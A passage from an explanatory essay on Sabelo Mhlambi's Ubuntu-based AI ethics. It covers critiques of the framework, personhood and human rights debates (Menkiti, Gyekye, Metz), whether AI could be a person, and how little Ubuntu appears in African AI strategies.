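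Mhlambi thinks the danger extends beyond formerly colonised countries. He cites the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe's view that the treatment of Black people under colonialism is the prototype for later oppression everywhere. His example is fingerprinting, which he says began in South Africa as a way to monitor Black people and eventually led to eugenics. He has the details wrong, since British officials in Bengal used fingerprints for identification first, and Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" before he began studying fingerprints. But the Bengal case supports the broader claim about as well as the South African one would, because a colonial government tried the method on its subjects before police forces in Europe adopted it.

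The Decolonial AI Manyfesto, which he helped draft, combines this economic concern with language about relationships. "Our destinies are intertwined," it says in a passage quoted in Chatham House's *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential* (2023). According to Mollema, it also calls for "decolonial governances" that grow out of particular communities. Mhlambi took from it the idea of many worlds within one, so that different peoples can find their own ways to deal with AI.

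In their 2023 article, Mhlambi and Tiribelli wrote that a single framework for addressing the effects of colonisation would be infeasible because people's experiences of it vary so much. This is hard to reconcile with using Ubuntu as a general standard. Mollema disagrees with them. He thinks local efforts have enough in common to form a global project, and that isolated ones will fail. Mhlambi could hold that each community should judge the AI it uses by its own standards, with Ubuntu as one of them. That would work for a lender's AI in one country, but it would not settle how to judge a single model that serves a hundred countries.

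His example of a better approach is Masakhane, a network of African researchers working on language technology. Its isiZulu name means roughly "we build together". In 2020 its members published machine translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, and some contributors had no formal training in the field. When Mhlambi described the group to Stanford HAI in March 2022, it was working on several East African languages and planned a fund for local creators of AI. He valued the fact that Africans were making finished products themselves instead of waiting for Google or Microsoft. This approach addresses several of his criticisms, since the people who will use the tools also choose the problems and gain the skills. It does less to address infrastructure, because a model that African researchers design still needs chips, and often cloud servers, from foreign companies.

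### Who could enforce it

None of the eight recommendations, as Accel AI lists them, specifies an institution that could enforce it. The proposal on community data comes closest, because owners of intellectual property can usually go to court, but legislators would first have to recognise a community as an owner and decide who may sign or cancel a licence on its behalf. The proposal on social ideals requires technology companies to act but does not specify who would check that they do. The proposals on participation, skills and climate do not specify who must act.

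In 2022 Mhlambi raised stronger measures as questions, without choosing among them, and these would fall to bodies with real powers. He asked whether the answer was to change a few rules, break up the corporations or replace the economic system. Competition authorities and courts would have to carry out a breakup, and for the largest platforms these would mainly be American. He also imagined Africa cutting off the big foreign corporations and building its own systems, which would take joint action by many governments. The Manyfesto names no one to enforce its community-based governance, and Masakhane can build alternatives but cannot compel a foreign lender to change its software.

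The lack of an enforcer is most a problem for his defence of slowness. A company that spends two years reaching consensus with the people its system will affect may lose the market to a faster competitor, unless a regulator makes both wait.

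## Disputes over Ubuntu as a standard for AI

Most critics of Ubuntu in AI ethics address a broad literature that includes Mhlambi's work. Kinfe Yilma of the University of Leeds (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, names Mhlambi among the scholars who want Ubuntu to complement a rationalist AI ethics, and doubts that it can. Others wrote about Ubuntu and personhood without discussing AI, but their arguments matter for any framework that relies on either concept.

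### Does Ubuntu change any verdict?

In a 2025 essay republished by the University of Cape Town, Anye Nyamnjoh, a researcher at the university's EthicsLab, argues that writing on Ubuntu and AI often follows the same pattern. An author lists familiar problems such as bias and data colonialism, introduces Ubuntu as the alternative to individualism, praises care and solidarity, and stops there. Nyamnjoh asks whether Ubuntu leads to different institutions, or to a different response to the economics of AI, than fairness or sustainability would. The essay does not mention Mhlambi. In an October 2025 talk, *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, Nyamnjoh warned of tokenism and urged scholars to use Ubuntu to shift power.

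He grants some exceptions, especially on privacy and consent. The usual model treats privacy as an individual's right to control their own data, and consent as what makes collecting it legitimate. But one person's data, such as a record of messages, often describes other people too. Companies also learn mostly from patterns across many people, and the results can deepen inequalities that no single customer can see. On a relational view, a group has to protect privacy through shared oversight.

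Nyamnjoh also credits Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), who use African feminism to challenge patriarchal readings of Ubuntu. They treat AI's environmental damage as a breach of a spiritual order that includes ancestors and future generations. He adds that they say little about what procedures should follow from this view.

The exception for privacy supports relational frameworks in general more than Ubuntu in particular. Nyamnjoh credits relational frameworks "like but not limited to Ubuntu", and feminist ethics supports much the same conclusion. Mhlambi therefore still needs a reason to prefer Ubuntu to the relational theories that Western philosophers already have. His case is stronger on institutions, because his proposal to let communities license their data would give them a power that individual consent does not.

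Yilma makes a similar complaint from the developer's side. He accepts that engineers can build values into technology, but only if the values are clear enough, and he doesn't see how a developer would turn "a person is a person through others" into a design. People have used Ubuntu as a worldview, an ethic, a guide to reconciliation and a business philosophy. A defender can reply that "fairness" was just as vague until researchers spent years turning it into measures, some of which conflict. That is a good answer to the charge that Ubuntu could never guide design, but anyone who gives it also concedes that much of the work remains.

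Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, attempt some of it. They object to treating trust as a property that developers can engineer and certify, and describe it as a relationship that people build over time. Drawing on earlier literature, they propose four principles:

- **Communitarianism:** the people a system affects take part in decisions about it, and it should benefit the community as a whole.
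- **Respect for others:** everyone has dignity, including people with reduced rational capacity, and communities as well as individuals give consent.
- **Integrity:** developers act honestly and take responsibility for failures, even where the law does not require it.
- **Design publicity:** developers publish a system's goals and the reasons for its design, as well as explanations of its outputs.

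Amugongo and colleagues then show how a team might apply these principles at each stage of software development, using two hypothetical cases. In the first, a program advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, clinicians and pharmacists would help choose the data, define success and devise the safety tests. Starting a strong antibiotic at once may be safest for the patient, but each use helps resistant bacteria spread. An ethic that puts relationships first ought to offer guidance on the hard question of how much risk one patient should bear for everyone else, but Amugongo and colleagues leave that balance to workshops.

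The second case, an AI tutor, gives a clearer result. They rule out replacing teachers as a goal because they regard education as something people do together. A conventional reviewer might approve the replacement if pupils learned as much, so a relational principle changes the verdict here. The principle is less helpful to a school that cannot find a mathematics teacher.

Nobody has yet shown that the principles build trust. Amugongo and colleagues call their work a theoretical model and acknowledge that it has no metrics for evaluating trust. They chose the four principles for their fit with community wellbeing rather than deriving them step by step from Ubuntu. Design publicity comes from earlier work on algorithmic transparency, and integrity is a common theme in research on trust. A developer could adopt much of the scheme without having heard of Ubuntu, which is close to Nyamnjoh's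 complaint.

### Can someone lose personhood and keep their rights?

The title of Mhlambi's paper describes Ubuntu as an ethical and human rights framework. Human rights are supposed to belong to everyone, however badly they behave. Yet Wright reports that the paper uses the phrase *akumu-Ntu lowo*, "not a person", for someone who has lost personhood by harming the community. The offender is still biologically human.

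If rights belong to persons in this sense, offenders lose their rights too. This is a serious problem for a framework aimed at automated decisions. Sentencing software scores people a court has just convicted, and their neighbours might well use Mhlambi's phrase about them. Convicted people need protection from degrading treatment however they have behaved.

African philosophers disagreed about the community's role in personhood long before anyone applied Ubuntu to AI. According to *Communitarianism in African Thought*, Menkiti held that the community defines the person, rather than qualities such as reason, will or memory. In his view, a human being becomes a person through social and ritual incorporation. This is close to Mhlambi's contrast between relationality and rationality. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought Menkiti gave the community too much authority. Horsthemke, in *African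 communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals*, contrasts Menkiti's "radical" communitarianism with Gyekye's "moderate" kind, in which personhood does not have to be earned.

Gyekye argues that people acquire status, habits and character, so there must already be a person to acquire them. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, he says that someone is a person "because of what he is, not because of what he acquires." The Akan of Ghana have an expression, *onnye 'nipa*, which, like the Zulu one, means that someone is not a person. Gyekye takes it as a moral judgement on conduct. That seems right, since the insult works only because people expect better of a human being than of an animal.

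His main argument is weaker. It shows that somebody exists before acquiring anything, but Menkiti can agree and call that somebody a human being who is not yet a person, just as a student exists before becoming a graduate. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "person". What matters for human rights is whether they depend on being human or on having become a good human being. If they depend on being human, *akumu-Ntu lowo* is only severe criticism. Menkiti's view is less reassuring on this point because he ranks duties above rights.

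Metz tries to secure rights within a relational ethic, and he tests his answer on the execution of convicted murderers. In *Human Dignity, Capital Punishment, and an African Moral Theory*, Metz (2010) agrees with the South African Constitutional Court that the death penalty violates dignity, but rejects eight reasons he finds in its 1995 judgment. He argues that each would also rule out some killings in defence of others that seem permissible, such as a peacekeeper killing an attacker to stop ethnic cleansing.

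His own argument starts from the idea that people have dignity because of their capacity for relationships. On this view, murderers have misused that capacity but not lost it. Such relationships combine identity, which means thinking of oneself and others as "we" and pursuing shared ends, with solidarity, which means helping others for their own sake.

Metz then argues that a person may use severe force only against someone responsible for a comparable wrong, and only when it is necessary and sufficient to protect the people the wrongdoer has put in danger. Killing the attacker can meet this condition, but executing the prisoner almost never does, because even if the execution deterred other murderers, the people it saved would not be those the prisoner had threatened.

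*A Relational Theory of Dignity and Human Rights* (Metz, 2024) extends the idea to rights in general. A rights violation is a serious degradation of someone's capacity to love and be loved, as when a torturer treats an innocent person with extreme hostility. Under such a theory, a prison might use a risk score to decide how closely to supervise a visit, but it could not treat a high score as proof that the prisoner no longer matters to anyone.

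Basing rights on the capacity Metz describes would repair Mhlambi's framework, but he would have to give up part of it. Individuals simply have this capacity, much as they have reason in the view Mhlambi attacks, and Metz says that using it requires the ability to make voluntary decisions. Mhlambi could keep personhood as an ideal that people reach through their conduct, but he could no longer make rights depend on it.

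Metz's theory also excludes some people. In 2010 he accepted that people with the most severe intellectual disabilities would lack dignity under it, but replied that Kant's theory has the same implication and that there are other reasons not to mistreat them. But the best argument against rationality as the measure of a person is that it excludes these people, so a replacement that also excludes them is much less appealing. By 2024 he gave more weight to the capacity to receive love, which almost everyone has, though he still seems to reserve full dignity for beings that can also give love.

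### Could an AI system be a person?

Wright reads Mhlambi as suggesting that if service to the community makes someone a person, a useful machine might qualify too. He says that "potentially a machine" could become *akumu-Ntu lowo*, and that an AI system's personhood would depend on such service. The system would lose that status if it spied on people or reduced them to data points.

It is unclear how much of this is Mhlambi's own view. The Berkman Klein Center's notice of the paper does not mention the idea that machines can be persons. Wright's reading also fits poorly with Mhlambi's complaint that AI helps people avoid responsibility, because a lender could blame software that had "lost its personhood" and carry on lending.

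In *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu* (2020), the Dutch researcher Dorine van Norren rejects the possibility that AI could be a person. She writes that *ntu* is the life force that connects all things, and that AI lacks it. She accepts that a machine can be intelligent, relate to people and alter a community, but she thinks a person must also have feeling, intuition, a soul and the capacity to grow morally.

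She was replying to the philosopher C. S. Wareham, who argued in 2020 that an African account of personhood could include AI systems, even though it seems hostile to them at first. Van Norren quotes Wareham as saying that AI systems could be "both subjects and objects of relationships of identity and solidarity."

Identity and solidarity are also the two parts of Metz's account, and his definitions show how much Wareham's claim would require. According to Metz, the subject of such a relationship must understand that others have their own goals and be able to help them out of sympathy. Its object must have a good of its own that others can promote. A chatbot that helps someone apply for a job behaves supportively, but that doesn't establish that it feels sympathy or that the applicant could do it any good in return. Metz thinks that, as far as anyone can tell, only human beings can fill both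 roles.

On Wareham's approach, evidence about a machine's capacities could in principle settle the question. Van Norren's reply is harder to test, at least where it relies on a life force, and it will not persuade people who don't believe in one. But it is closer to Mhlambi's own language, since he explains *ntu* in terms of cosmic unity. Metz deliberately leaves out the supernatural, so anyone who uses his theory to answer the question about machines is using a somewhat different Ubuntu from Mhlambi's.

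Chatbots that simulate relationships, the subject of Rennie Naidoo's 2026 article, raise a more immediate problem because users can feel cared for whether or not anyone cares for them. Under Wright's test of service, that comfort might count in the chatbot's favour. Van Norren's argument about care robots counts against the chatbot, because she thinks that looking after elders also helps the carer become a fuller person. A machine that takes over this work deprives the elder of company and the younger carer of a chance to grow.

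Van Norren's view distinguishes AI that helps people care for each other from AI that replaces their care, without settling whether machines can be persons. In the published version of her paper, *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, she accepts that AI may help families and communities to provide care. For example, a device that reminds a grandmother to take her pills might let her stay at home with her family, but a companion that chats with her every evening might persuade relatives that they needn't visit. On van Norren's view, the grandmother's consent would not be enough to justify the companion, because her grandchildren lose something too.

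### Has Ubuntu shaped governance?

Yilma looked for Ubuntu in the national AI strategies of Mauritius, Egypt, Ghana, Benin and Rwanda, the only African ones published in English when he wrote. He also examined continent-wide plans, including a 2021 blueprint from the intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa and the African Union's July 2024 strategy. He concluded that none of them sets out a clear African ethics of AI, and that among the national strategies only Benin's even implies Ubuntu.

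The others mostly rely on international guidelines or say little about ethics. Mauritius mentions a code of ethics without saying what it contains. Egypt's later charter interprets guidelines from UNESCO, the OECD and the European Union. Ghana planned to review and circulate the UNESCO and OECD guidelines, and Rwanda promised practical guidelines of its own.

Even for Benin, the evidence of Ubuntu's influence is weak. Yilma cites a list of concepts that includes people, the planet, peace and solidarity, but Benin's drafters could have written the whole list without thinking of Ubuntu. "People, planet, prosperity, peace" opens a well-known United Nations formula for the Sustainable Development Goals. Most of the remaining items, including transparency, non-maleficence, privacy and solidarity, match the principles that Jobin and colleagues found in AI guidelines around the world in 2019.

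Sources disagree about whether Rwanda's approach to AI draws on Ubuntu. *Culturally Anchored Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a study of AI governance in African universities, describes Rwanda's strategy as incorporating Ubuntu principles. Yilma found nothing in the country's 2023 policy that refers to Ubuntu or reflects it. The disagreement may depend on whether shared values count as Ubuntu when nobody uses the word.

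The African Union's AI strategy refers to Ubuntu, so Yilma's closing claim that no continental initiative does so is too strong. He quotes the passage, in which future ethical guidelines are to respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". That description is a poor summary of Mhlambi's position, since he presents Ubuntu mainly as an account of how individuals become fully human. The passage also gives governments no definite duty. Yilma thinks the drafters saw AI mainly as a threat to African values and did not use those values to define what AI should do.

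A standard could reasonably start from the threat AI poses to African ethical values. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, argues that companies' motives for adopting AI may directly oppose communal relationships and a dignity grounded in personhood. But a government would still have to decide what to forbid. In 2024, an African Union expert panel recommended defining an African AI ethics, but the final strategy dropped that goal.

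Human rights bodies have gone little further. In a non-binding 2021 resolution, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to consider African values, including Ubuntu, when they regulate AI. UNESCO's recommendation of the same year is also non-binding and does not mention Ubuntu by name, but a member of its drafting group says that a passage on interconnected societies was meant to bring in Ubuntu, along with Buddhism and Taoism.

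Yilma found no trace of Ubuntu in Smart Africa's blueprint, even though South Africa led the work on it. South Africa's 2011 white paper on foreign policy opens with a page on Ubuntu, but van Norren says the rest of the document does not apply the idea consistently. Yilma also notes that South Africans left the word out of their final constitution. He cites research by Christian Gade, which found that Ubuntu played no significant role in the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, despite Tutu's account of the commission's work.

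Yilma takes this record as evidence that Ubuntu is neither a continent-wide ethic nor a firmly established one in southern Africa. He notes that Mhlambi himself places it in southern Africa. But weak adherence to a moral standard, such as human rights, does not refute it. The record is stronger evidence against the claim that Ubuntu already guides African AI policy. It also contains no sign that Mhlambi influenced any of these documents. Yilma cites his work as scholarship but does not trace any provision to it.

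The African Commission published a draft study on AI for comment in April 2025. The study names Ubuntu as a framework that contains values such as solidarity and interconnectedness, and says developers should build African values into AI. It leaves "African stakeholders" to work out which values those are. Yilma observes that this wording seems to leave out AI companies based outside Africa, which are the companies Mhlambi criticises most.
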